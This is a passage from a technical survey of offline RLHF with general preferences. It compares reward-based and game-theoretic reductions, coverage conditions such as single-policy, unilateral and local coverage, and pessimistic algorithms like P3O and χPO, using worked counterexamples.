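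Asking raters about individual actions avoids the need for trajectory coverage. Zhan and colleagues analyse comparisons between two actions in the same state, where raters judge each action by the total reward it would bring if all later actions were optimal. The data must cover the states that the best policy visits and, in this version, a wide range of alternative actions. The relevant reward differences are also smaller, which reduces the exponential factor. But raters would have to predict the results of optimal behaviour they may never have seen.

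### Why covering one policy is enough

All these guarantees assume that the learner knows the link function, that its slope is positive over the relevant range, and that the class of candidate rewards or policies contains the right one. The labels must also determine the reward at the level where the learner measures coverage, which they did not do in the robot example.

The most important premise is that one number for each option settles every comparison. To compare the target π* with the learned policy π̂, the proofs measure both against the same baseline and subtract:

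J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J(π_ref)] − [J(π̂) − J(π_ref)],

where J is the expected reward. Pessimism makes the second bracket safe, because a policy that the data cover poorly receives a low estimate and the learner avoids it. Only the first bracket needs accurate data. The learner never needs a record of π* competing against π̂, or against any other policy that the data lack.

General preferences do not allow this subtraction. Suppose a and b each beat a baseline response 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they have the same reward, so each must beat the other half the time. Under general preferences, a might always beat b or always lose to it, and only comparisons between the two could show which. This is why single-policy coverage, which is enough when a scalar reward exists, cannot guarantee finding a von Neumann winner.

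## Why data on the best policy are not enough for general preferences

When preferences come from a hidden reward, a dataset that covers one good policy lets a pessimistic learner do nearly as well as that policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that this guarantee does not extend to general preferences. Its Theorem 7.1 describes two problems with the same responses and data policy but different preference functions. In each problem, some von Neumann winner has a concentrability coefficient of at most 2, so the data policy produces each of the winner's responses at least half as often as the winner does. For any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the two problems, even though the learner knows that the true preference function is one of these two.

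### The construction behind the theorem

The proof uses one prompt and four responses. Responses a, b and c tie with one another in both problems, and d never appears in the data. The problems differ only in how the other three responses fare against d:

| Response | Margin against d in problem 1 | Margin against d in problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −1 |
| b | −1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | −1 |

Always giving a is a von Neumann winner in problem 1, because a ties with everything. The same is true of b in problem 2. The data policy gives a and b with probability 1/C each and c the rest of the time, so both winners have a coefficient of C. Setting C = 2 gives the theorem's bound. Every recorded comparison is a coin flip under both preference functions, so the learner cannot tell from the data which problem it faces.

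No policy does well in both problems. Let π(a) be the probability that the learner's policy gives a, and so on. In problem 1, the most damaging opponents are c, which beats d, and d, which beats b but loses to c. The duality gap is therefore twice the larger of π(d) and π(b) − π(c). In problem 2, d beats both a and c, so the gap is 2(π(a) + π(c)). There are two cases:

- If π(a) + π(c) is at least 1/4, the gap in problem 2 is at least 1/2.
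- Otherwise, π(b) + π(d) is more than 3/4, so π(b) − π(c) and π(d) add up to more than 1/2. One of them must exceed 1/4, which makes the gap in problem 1 more than 1/2.

Every policy therefore has a gap of at least 1/2 in one of the problems. (The published proof starts the first case at 1/2 instead of 1/4, which leaves some policies out, but the conclusion is correct.) The theorem's figure of 1/8 is lower because it comes from a general inequality about distinguishing two distributions. A policy that gives b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each has a gap of 1/2 in both problems, so the lower bound of 1/2 cannot be raised here.

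### A simpler example

Three responses are enough to show the same effect. In this simplified example, which is not from the paper, the data policy gives a and b equally often, raters are evenly split between them, and c never appears. There are two possible worlds:

- In world 1, a beats c 75% of the time, and c always beats b.
- In world 2, b beats c 75% of the time, and c always beats a.

On the signed scale, world 1 has ℓ(a, c) = 0.5 and ℓ(c, b) = 1, and world 2 swaps a and b. Always giving a is a von Neumann winner in world 1, and always giving b is one in world 2. Each of these policies has a coefficient of 2. (A winner in world 1 can also give b up to a third of the time, which lowers the coefficient to 4/3.)

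| Policy | Duality gap in world 1 | Duality gap in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0 | 2 |
| Always b | 2 | 0 |
| a and b equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always c | 1 | 1 |
| Each response equally often | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The last policy has the smallest worst-case duality gap across the two worlds. Because the worlds mirror each other, the learner can do no better than to give a and b equally often. Suppose it gives c with probability s. In world 1, a then beats the policy by a margin of s/2, and c beats it by (1 − s)/4. The larger margin is smallest when the two are equal, at s = 1/3. Both are then 1/6, so the duality gap is 1/3 and some opponent beats the policy 58% of the time.

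Another million comparisons between a and b would not help distinguish the two worlds, but five comparisons between a and c almost certainly would. In world 2, c would win all five, while in world 1 that would happen about once in a thousand attempts.

The best hedge gives c a third of the time, although no rater has ever judged c. Pessimism can make this worse. If the learner treats every win rate for c as plausible, from always beating the other two responses to always losing to them, the policy with the best worst case gives c half the time. If preferences came from a hidden reward, a pessimistic learner would avoid c, but in a game an opponent can use c whether or not the learner does. Gupta and colleagues trace problems of this kind to systematic gaps in the data combined with intransitive preferences. They conclude that pessimistic methods cannot easily compete even with policies whose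 responses the data cover well.

### What a hidden reward rules out

Neither world is possible under the Bradley–Terry model. If a and b tie, then r(a) = r(b), so

P(c ≻ a) = σ(r(c) − r(a)) = σ(r(c) − r(b)) = P(c ≻ b).

In world 1, these two probabilities are 25% and 100%. The argument works for any strictly increasing link.

Under the reward assumption, we still don't know how good c is, but r(c) affects a and b equally, so it cannot change the choice between them. With general preferences, that choice can depend entirely on a response that is missing from the data.

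Because reward differences add up, assuming a reward also lets the learner infer the win rate of a pair that raters never compared from compared pairs that link the two responses. For 1,000 responses, a chain of 999 compared pairs determines all 499,500 win rates. Under a general preference function, each win rate can take any value, whatever the others are, so a comparison gives information only about the pair that raters compared.

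The loss does not require a strict cycle. In world 1, a beats c, c beats b, and a and b tie. No reward is compatible with this tie, because under any reward the first two preferences would require a to beat b.

### Unilateral coverage

*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) identifies a stronger condition that makes offline learning possible in zero-sum games where two players act in the same environment. The condition, unilateral coverage, requires the data to cover every pair of policies in which at least one player uses its equilibrium policy. In the three-response example, the data would have to include comparisons of the winner with c, but not comparisons between the other two responses. If one of 1,000 responses is the winner, unilateral coverage requires the 999 pairs that contain it, not all 499,500.

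This is enough for preferences over single responses, by a version of Jiang and Xie's argument. Let L(π, π′) be a valid lower bound on the margin by which π beats π′. The learner chooses the policy π̂ that maximizes the lowest value of L over all opponents. Let π* be a von Neumann winner, and let ν be the opponent for which L(π*, ν) is lowest.

1. Because the bounds are valid, the true worst margin of π̂ is at least its lowest value of L.
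2. By the choice of π̂, that value is at least L(π*, ν).
3. The winner never loses on average, so ℓ(π*, ν) is at least 0. Therefore π̂ loses to any opponent by at most ℓ(π*, ν) − L(π*, ν), which is the uncertainty about the winner's result against ν.

As with a reward, errors about the learned policy drop out. But the remaining uncertainty concerns a pair of policies, and ν depends on the data and the method of calculating the bounds. Guaranteeing a small error in advance therefore requires data that cover the winner against every opponent that could be ν. *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (2022) gives a similar intuition, that a learner needs data on these pairs to verify that each equilibrium policy is a best response to the other.

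For games with S states, H steps, and A and B actions for the two players, Cui and Du's algorithm has a duality gap of order √(C\*SABH³/n) after n recorded episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. C\* measures how well the data satisfy unilateral coverage. The algorithm does not require C\* or the equilibrium as input. It calculates a pessimistic value for each player, working backwards from the last step and solving a small game in each state.

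This condition is much harder to meet for language models. If both responses in each record are drawn independently from π_ref, a comparison between the winner and c can appear only if π_ref sometimes gives c. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* defines a unilateral coefficient for this case, which is the winner's single-policy coefficient times the largest single-policy coefficient of any opponent. If opponents can give any response, that largest coefficient is 1 divided by the probability of π_ref's rarest response. Suppose π_ref gives a and b 49.5% of the time each and c 1% of the time. The policy that always gives a has a single-policy coefficient of about 2 but a unilateral coefficient of about 202. With a million possible responses, the unilateral coefficient is at least a million.

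### In what sense the condition is necessary

Cui and Du also show that no weaker coverage condition guarantees success in every game. Their proof uses two games in which the first player chooses up or down to maximise the payoff, and the second chooses left or right to minimise it.

| Choices | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, left | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
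| Up, right | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Down, left | 0 | 1 | No |
| Down, right | 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes |

The equilibrium is (up, left) in game 1 and (down, right) in game 2. The data cover both pairs and lack only one unilateral deviation, yet every pair of policies has a duality gap of at least 0.25 in one of the games.

Unilateral coverage is "necessary" only in a limited sense. A learner may still solve a particular game without it, and Cui and Du note that other minimal conditions could exist, neither stronger nor weaker than theirs. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that covering only the equilibrium is also insufficient when several agents learn from preference feedback. The proof shows that an algorithm that succeeded with only this coverage could also solve the ordinary version of the problem, which is impossible.

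This does not immediately settle the question for the preference games in this literature, because those games are symmetric (swapping two responses flips the sign of the margin) and Cui and Du's two games are not. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* therefore needed a new construction.

No symmetric example with only two responses works if the two responses in each record are drawn independently. If the data cover a winner in each possible world and the winners differ, the data must contain both responses, and so also comparisons between them, which reveal the better one. An example needs at least one more response, whose results against the first two remain unknown.

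Gao and colleagues had conjectured that learning from general preferences requires stronger coverage. Theorem 7.1 supports the conjecture by ruling out guarantees based on single-policy coverage, but it does not show that every preference game requires full unilateral coverage.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

*Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) argues that unilateral coverage is often more than a learner needs. Its theorem requires coverage of the one opponent that does best under the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data. The data need not cover opponents that could not plausibly win. For example, if raters reject gibberish under every candidate preference function, the data do not have to compare the winner with every possible string of gibberish.

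This is an improvement, but it does not help in the three-response example. Nothing is known about c, so it might always win, which makes it the optimistic best response. The relaxation depends on prior knowledge that limits how good an unseen response could be. For a language model, such knowledge may rule out most responses, but it still leaves fluent, competitive answers that the data policy rarely gives.

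Another objection is that nobody can check unilateral coverage before solving the game. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls the condition circular because it refers to an equilibrium that the learner is still trying to find. This makes it hard to decide in advance which comparisons to collect. It matters less afterwards, because the learner can calculate the lowest value of L for the learned policy without knowing the equilibrium, and that value is itself a guarantee if the bounds are valid. Theorists still use the condition, including in *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026).

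### Structure that could fill in missing pairs

A learner might avoid the problem by assuming that preferences have some structure, but less than a reward would impose. One candidate assumption is strong stochastic transitivity, which Chawla and colleagues tested in language models. *Feeling the Bern* (2016) uses a version in which a higher-ranked option beats any third option at least as often as a lower-ranked one does.

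This condition is strong enough to make single-policy coverage sufficient. Suppose y* is ranked first and makes up a fraction 1/C of π_ref's responses. The argument uses the win rate against π_ref as the reward:

1. The condition implies that y* has the highest win-rate reward. A pessimistic learner can therefore find a response y whose reward is within ε of the best, using data that cover only y*.
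2. Since y does no better than y* against any opponent, its shortfall against y* itself contributes to the total and nothing offsets it. This shortfall is ℓ(y*, y)/2, and y* is the opponent 1/C of the time, so ℓ(y*, y) is at most 2Cε.
3. No opponent beats y more often than y* does. The duality gap of y is therefore at most 4Cε.

With C = 2 and ε = 0.01, y wins at least 48% of the time against every opponent. But strong stochastic transitivity excludes cycles, which are the main reason for using general preferences. The assumption also often fails in practice. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) fitted a more flexible model to professional StarCraft II matches, and more than 70% of the triples of players in that model violated a condition of this kind.

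Lee and Chen's model allows cycles but assumes that the table of log-odds for all pairs is approximately low-rank, meaning that a few numbers for each option nearly determine the whole table. Low rank alone does not solve the coverage problem. A table in which swapping two options flips the sign always has an even rank, so any such 3 × 3 table has rank 2 unless every pair ties. Bradley–Terry tables also have rank 2. If we replace 100% with 99% to keep the log-odds finite, world 1, world 2 and a world with a hidden reward are therefore equally simple by this measure.

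Their recovery theorem instead requires every pair to have some chance of being compared, and its main version requires these chances to be roughly equal. The mean squared error in the estimated win rates then shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the average number of opponents each option has faced. The theorem covers data where pairs are missing at random, but not data where one option never appears.

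Known features can help with a missing response. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* describes each response y by a list of d features, φ(y), and assumes that

P(a ≻ b) = σ(φ(a)ᵀΘφ(b)),

where σ is a known link and Θ is an unknown matrix for which swapping a and b flips the sign of the score. The model allows cycles, but it also connects different pairs. If c's features are the average of a's and b's, and a and b tie, then c must tie with both of them. That would rule out both worlds in the example.

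Θ has d(d − 1)/2 unknown numbers. With ten features, the 45 win rates among ten responses are enough to determine Θ, as long as none of the ten feature lists is a weighted sum of the others. The learner could then predict the result for any other pair. The paper studies online learning, but *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same principle to fixed datasets. It requires the data to cover only the features of the equilibrium and its unilateral deviations.

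The features must be informative and fixed in advance. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to produce a list of numbers for each response, and calculates preferences from pairs of these lists. The model learned cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. The paper also proves that, with enough numbers per response, such a model can represent any preference function. But if the lists can take any values, the model can represent both world 1 and world 2, and comparisons between a and b cannot determine which is correct. Any prediction about c then depends on how the trained network generalises from similar text.

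Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, measure how much a given assumption helps. For each pair of responses, they take the largest ratio, over any two candidate preference functions, of the functions' disagreement on that pair to their average disagreement on the data. In the three-response example, the two worlds agree on all the data but disagree about a against c, so the ratio for that pair is infinite. If the features determine c's results from those of a and b, the ratio is finite even though c never appears in the data. Their theorem still requires unilateral coverage, but only in the sense that the ratio, averaged over the two players' responses, stays bounded whenever one player follows the equilibrium.

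## Which pessimistic guarantees survive in preference games

With a hidden reward, a pessimistic learner keeps every reward function that fits the data and judges each policy by the least favourable one. The direct counterpart for general preferences keeps every preference function that fits the data and judges each policy by the lowest win rate that any of these functions gives it against any opponent. This works if the data have unilateral coverage. Gupta and colleagues use a small example to show what happens without this coverage.

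### A response that no rater has seen

There are three responses. The data establish that y₁ always beats y₂, but y₃ never appears, so its win rates against the other two could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose a policy gives the responses with probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃. Under the least favourable preference function, every comparison that the data leave open goes against the learner:

- Against y₁, the learner ties when it also gives y₁ and otherwise loses, so its win rate is π₁/2.
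- Against y₂, it wins with y₁ and ties with y₂, so its win rate is π₁ + π₂/2.
- Against y₃, it ties when it also gives y₃ and otherwise loses, so its win rate is π₃/2.

An opponent that randomises can't hold the learner below the lowest of these. The second win rate is never lower than the first, so the worst case is half the smaller of π₁ and π₃. This is highest when both are ½, which guarantees a win rate of 25%. (One step of the published proof sets y₃'s opponents to win every time where it needs them to lose, but the conclusion is correct.)

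The pessimistic policy therefore gives y₃ half the time, although no rater has judged it. Let γ be the true probability that y₁ beats y₃. Against this policy, y₁ ties with itself half the time and faces y₃ the other half, so it wins with probability 1/4 + γ/2. (The paper prints 1/2 + γ/2, which would mean y₁ always wins when γ = 1, even though half the comparisons are ties.) If y₃ is gibberish and γ is 1, the policy loses 75% of the time to a response that the data cover well.

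More unseen responses make this worse. With nine, the same calculation gives a policy that assigns equal probability to y₁ and each unseen response. If y₁ in fact always beats each of them, it beats this policy 95% of the time.

The problem here is with the goal, which the algorithm achieves correctly. The duality gap depends only on a policy's lowest win rate, so the policy with the best worst-case win rate also has the smallest worst-case duality gap. If a learner must guard against every opponent and every preference function that the data allow, giving y₃ half the time is the best it can do.

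### Why the same principle has opposite effects

If a hidden reward produced the preferences, the learner would avoid y₃, because its reward could be very low.

In the game, the opponent might also give y₃. The least favourable assumption is then that y₃ beats every other response, so only y₃ itself is certain not to lose to it. Pessimism makes an unseen response look bad when the learner gives it and good when the opponent does. The learner therefore protects itself against an opponent who gives y₃ by giving y₃ too.

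### Restricting the opponent

Gupta and colleagues' solution is to let the opponent use only policies that the data cover. The table shows how this changes the example.

| Policy | Lowest win rate against any opponent | Lowest win rate if opponents give only y₁ and y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Always y₁ | 0% | 50% |
| y₁ and y₃ equally often | 25% | 25% |
| Each response equally often | 17% | 17% |
| Always y₃ | 0% | 0% |

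The learner now always gives y₁, even though it could still give y₃, because y₃ might lose to both responses the opponent can use.

With many responses, "covered" needs a more general definition. Gupta and colleagues consider a set of policies that meets the following condition for any two of its policies and any two plausible preference functions P₁ and P₂. The average of (P₁ − P₂)² when the two policies compete must be at most C times its average when both responses come from the data policy. C therefore limits how much the competition can magnify the uncertainty in the data. One such set contains every policy that gives each response at most √C times as often as the data policy does. If preferences are linear in known features of the two responses, a policy can belong to such a set even when its responses never appear in the data, as long as the data cover their features.

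Let π̂ be the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against opponents in this set. Lemma 3.2 states that, for every covered policy π,

P(π̂ ≻ π) ≥ ½ − 2√(Cε),

where ε is the largest average difference between two plausible preference functions on pairs drawn from the data policy. With C = 4 and ε = 0.0001, for example, π̂ wins at least 46% of the time against every covered policy.

The proof resembles the earlier argument for unilateral coverage, but it replaces the von Neumann winner of the full game with the winner π° of the game in which both players must use covered policies:

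1. The true preference function is one of the plausible ones. The true win rate of π̂ against any covered policy is therefore at least its worst-case win rate.
2. Since π̂ has the highest worst-case win rate, this is at least the worst-case win rate of π°. Let ν be the covered opponent and P̃ the plausible function that produce the worst case for π°.
3. Under the true preferences, π° wins at least half the time against ν. Its win rate under P̃ can fall below one half only by the difference between P̃ and the true function on this pair of policies.
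4. Both π° and ν are covered, so the average squared difference on this pair is at most C times its average on the data. A difference between two probabilities is at most 1, so its square is no larger than its absolute value, and the average on the data is at most ε. The shortfall is therefore at most √(Cε).

This is half the shortfall in the lemma, because the last step of the published proof is less direct. Using the squared difference directly also tightens the bound. With n comparisons, the average squared difference on the data typically shrinks as 1/n, so the shortfall shrinks as √(C/n), the usual rate for pessimistic learning.

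The error still depends more heavily on coverage than it does with a reward. If covered policies can give a response up to ten times as often as the data policy does, the product of two such ratios can reach 100, so C is 100 and the error can grow tenfold. With a reward, the error grows only by a factor of √10, or about three, because the learner compares each policy with the data policy instead of with another covered policy.

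### What the restriction gives up

Like the guarantee for rewards, the lemma ensures that the learner does nearly as well as every policy the data cover. But it does not bound the duality gap, because the learner may still lose to opponents the data do not cover. If y₃ always beats y₁, the policy that always gives y₁ has a duality gap of 2, the largest possible.

A policy can also satisfy the lemma perfectly without being close to a von Neumann winner. In the previous section's three-response example, where c never appeared in the data, the policy that always gives a and the policy that always gives b both tie with every covered policy. One of them is a von Neumann winner, but the other always loses to c. The lemma is therefore consistent with Theorem 7.1.

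How much this matters depends on the likely competitors. Most other policies trained from the same model and data may be covered, but a rival system with a very different style may not be.

### From the restricted game to a training method

Searching over every covered opponent and every plausible preference function is impractical for a language model. Gupta and colleagues' practical algorithm, P3O, makes three approximations:

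- A KL penalty for moving away from the data policy replaces the set of covered opponents. A parameter α sets the strength of this penalty relative to the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.
- A running average of the learner's past policies, mixed with the data policy, stands in for the best opponent.
- Instead of keeping a set of plausible preference functions, the algorithm continues to train the preference model while it trains the policy. The model tries to lower the current policy's win rate, with a penalty for contradicting the original fit on the data. (The paper prints this penalty with the wrong sign, which would reward the model for contradicting the data.)

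A second version, PRPO, does the same with a Bradley–Terry reward in place of the preference model.

Gupta and colleagues first tested the underlying objective by brute force on games with three responses and 500 comparisons, in which the data policy gave y₃ between 0% and 20% of the time. When y₃ was a poor response and rarely appeared, the version with a data-based penalty on the opponent did consistently well. When y₃ was good, a method without pessimism could do well with even a few comparisons. The score was the lowest win rate against responses that the data covered, which is what the restricted game protects, so these tests do not measure the loss of protection against other responses.

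They then trained a 770-million-parameter language model to summarise online posts and an 8-billion-parameter one to answer as a helpful assistant. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged their responses against the reference model's. On summarisation, P3O and PRPO reached higher win rates than DPO, REINFORCE (a standard reward-based method) and Nash-EMA (a game-based method without pessimism). DPO became much worse with prolonged training, while P3O and PRPO did not.

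On the assistant task, Nash-EMA matched the pessimistic methods' win rates against the reference model, but its answers were 40–50% longer and more than half of them were lists. When the judge's instructions asked for concise as well as helpful answers, P3O and PRPO did much better against Nash-EMA. REINFORCE's answers were almost always lists. On summarisation, REINFORCE also wrote overly long summaries, even though it stayed closer to the reference model in KL divergence than P3O or PRPO did. This fits the earlier theory that KL divergence is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved into regions where the learned model is unreliable.

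These results support pessimism about the preference model, but they do not test restricting the opponent. Gupta and colleagues set α to zero in the language-model experiments because the data policy and the reference model were similar. PRPO, which assumes a hidden reward, also achieved much of the improvement.

### Pessimistic rewards inside self-play

Self-play offers another way to reuse pessimism. Each round is an ordinary reward problem, so the learner could estimate that round's reward from the data and give it to a pessimistic algorithm. But the dataset's labels measure results against the data policy, not π_t, so the learner has to rely on a fitted preference model.

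Suppose the fitted margin is ℓ̂(y, y′) and its error is at most w(y, y′). A pessimistic learner would use the lower bound L(y, y′) = ℓ̂(y, y′) − w(y, y′). Swapping the two responses flips the sign of ℓ̂ but not of w, so L(y, y′) and L(y′, y) no longer add up to zero. The game between two copies of the learner would then no longer be zero-sum, so the argument that one learner can play both sides fails.

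The self-play proof shows where the errors go. The learner's own reward in round t is now −w(π_t, π_t) instead of zero, where w of two policies is the average error when they compete. If the algorithm's regret over T rounds is Reg(T), any opponent π beats the average policy by at most

Reg(T)/T + the average over rounds of [2w(π, π_t) − w(π_t, π_t)].

The data must therefore cover the opponent paired with the learner's own policies, which nobody knows before training. The factor of two arises because the learner uses the reward for a response to decide whether to give it, and the proof also uses that reward to bound how well an opponent could do with the same response. A low estimate is cautious for choosing a response but overconfident for bounding what an opponent could do with it.

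In the example with y₁, y₂ and y₃, the lower bounds make the result depend on the starting policy. If the learner starts by giving each response equally often, y₁ has the highest reward and the learner settles on it. If it starts by giving y₃ most of the time, every other response appears to lose to y₃, so the learner settles on y₃.

### A penalty that keeps the symmetry

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* avoids these problems by leaving the estimated margins alone and penalising the policy instead. Its iterative version of χPO works as follows:

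1. Fit a preference function ℓ̂ to the comparisons by least squares, considering only functions whose sign flips when the responses are swapped.
2. Draw m further pairs of responses from π_ref. These need no labels from raters.
3. Start with π₁ = π_ref. In each round, draw one response from the current policy and use ℓ̂ to score every other response against it.
4. Choose the next policy by least squares on the m pairs, so that the difference between the rewards it implies for two responses matches the difference between their scores.
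5. After T rounds, output a uniform mixture of all the policies.

If the fit in step 4 were perfect and used average scores, the new policy would maximise its margin against the current one minus two penalties. The first is χPO's combination of χ² and KL penalties, with weight β. Its χ² part limits the probability of any response to about 1 + 1/β times its probability under π_ref. The second penalty keeps the new policy close to the current one.

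The same penalty applies to both sides of the game, so a single learner is still enough. A simplified version of the argument, with one prompt and only the χ² penalty, shows what this achieves. As before, C(π) is the average of π/π_ref over responses from π, and ε is the root-mean-square error of ℓ̂ on the data.

1. Low regret on the penalised rewards means that, averaged over rounds, ℓ̂(π, π_t) is at most Reg(T)/T + βC(π) − βC(π_t).
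2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error of ℓ̂ when π competes with π_t is at most ε√(C(π)C(π_t)). This is never more than ε²C(π)/(4β) + βC(π_t).
3. When these are added, the two terms that contain C(π_t) cancel.

Any opponent π therefore beats the average policy by at most

Reg(T)/T + C(π)(β + ε²/(4β)),

which is Reg(T)/T + εC(π) if β = ε/2. As in the reward case, the penalty takes care of the learner's own coverage. But C(π) remains, and here π is any opponent rather than one good policy of our choosing.

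### Local coverage

The paper's Theorem 7.2 states the guarantee for the full algorithm. Let G(C) be the extra margin that the best possible opponent gains against the learned policy, compared with the best opponent whose χ²-divergence from π_ref is at most C. Up to constants, the duality gap is at most the smallest value, over all C ≥ 1, of

G(C) + C × [V ln(|Π|/δ)/√m + ln(|Π||ℒ|/δ)/√n].

Here n is the number of labelled comparisons, |Π| and |ℒ| are the numbers of candidate policies and preference functions, V limits the size of the implied rewards, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Π must contain every ideal policy update, and ℒ must contain the true preference function. The bound holds for all values of C at once, so the learner does not have to choose one.

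The guarantee is useful if the data cover some nearly optimal opponent of the learned policy well. The paper calls this local coverage. It does not require the data to cover every opponent, so it can hold when unilateral coverage fails. For example, if the strongest reply to the learned policy is common in the data, the guarantee is still useful even if millions of weaker replies never appear.

Theorem 7.1 still applies under this condition, though. In the example where a and b tie and c never appears, nothing in the data moves the algorithm away from giving a and b equally often. In both possible worlds, c beats this policy by a margin of 0.25, while every covered opponent ties with it. G(C) therefore stays at 0.25 for every finite C, however many comparisons the data contain.

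If π_ref gave c 1% of the time and a and b 49.5% each, no opponent would have a C(π) above 100, and G(C) would be zero for a large enough C. The unilateral coefficient in that case was about 202, so the improvement is modest when the dangerous opponent is rare.

We cannot check local coverage from the dataset, because G(C) depends on the true results of opponents missing from the data. Without G(C), the remaining term bounds how badly the learned policy can lose to covered opponents, much as Lemma 3.2 does. The two methods therefore give similar guarantees against covered opponents, and assuming local coverage turns this into a bound on the duality gap.

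The iterative method is computationally simpler because it needs only a series of regressions and no search for the worst preference function. But with plenty of unlabelled pairs, the theorem sets the number of rounds to about n, the number of comparisons, so 10,000 comparisons would require about 10,000 regressions and produce a mixture of about 10,000 policies. The summarisation experiments described earlier tested χPO with a hidden reward, not the iterative version.

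### Games with a KL penalty

Another approach instead targets the equilibrium of the game in which a KL penalty with weight β is subtracted from every player's payoff. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) take the worst case over opponents and plausible preference functions in this game. Their error shrinks as √(C/n), where C measures how well the data cover the equilibrium policy against every opponent. They doubt that C is small enough in practice, citing a training run in which the average ratio between the new and old models' probabilities exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion. Two papers from 2026 drop explicit pessimism, fitting the payoffs by least squares and solving the penalised game directly. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap in the penalised game then shrinks as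 1/n, because small errors in the policy widen the gap only in proportion to their square. However, the bound still requires unilateral coverage, and it grows as 1/β³ when β is small, a factor of a million at β = 0.01. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* requires the data to cover every deviation by one player while the others follow the reference policy. Developers can check this in advance because they know the reference policy, but the bound for m players includes a factor of e^(m/β), which is about 485 million for two players at β = 0.1.

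### The reductions compared

In the table, "coverage" means what a fixed dataset must contain, and "information lost" means what the reduction ignores about the raters' preferences.

| Reduction | Target | Main assumptions | Coverage needed | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reward with pessimism | Highest expected reward | Known link function; candidate rewards include the true one | One good policy, relative to a baseline | Cycles and anything else that no reward can express |
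| Win rate against the data policy | Highest win rate against that policy | Both responses in each record are independent draws from it | One good policy | Results against every other opponent |
| Two-copy game or self-play with new comparisons | Von Neumann winner | A preference function exists; the efficient two-copy method also needs preferences over final states | None in advance, but the learner must explore | None |
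| Worst case over all opponents | Von Neumann winner | Candidate preference functions include the true one | Unilateral coverage | None if the coverage condition holds |
| Worst case over covered opponents | At least half the comparisons against every covered policy | Candidate preference functions include the true one | Only what defines the covered set | Results against uncovered opponents |
| Self-play with a χ² penalty | Von Neumann winner | Candidates include the true preference function and every ideal policy update | A nearly optimal opponent of the learned policy | Any extra advantage of uncovered opponents |
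| Game with a KL penalty | Equilibrium of the penalised game | Candidate payoff functions include the true one | Unilateral coverage, or every policy paired with the reference policy | Part of the advantage of opponents far from the reference model |
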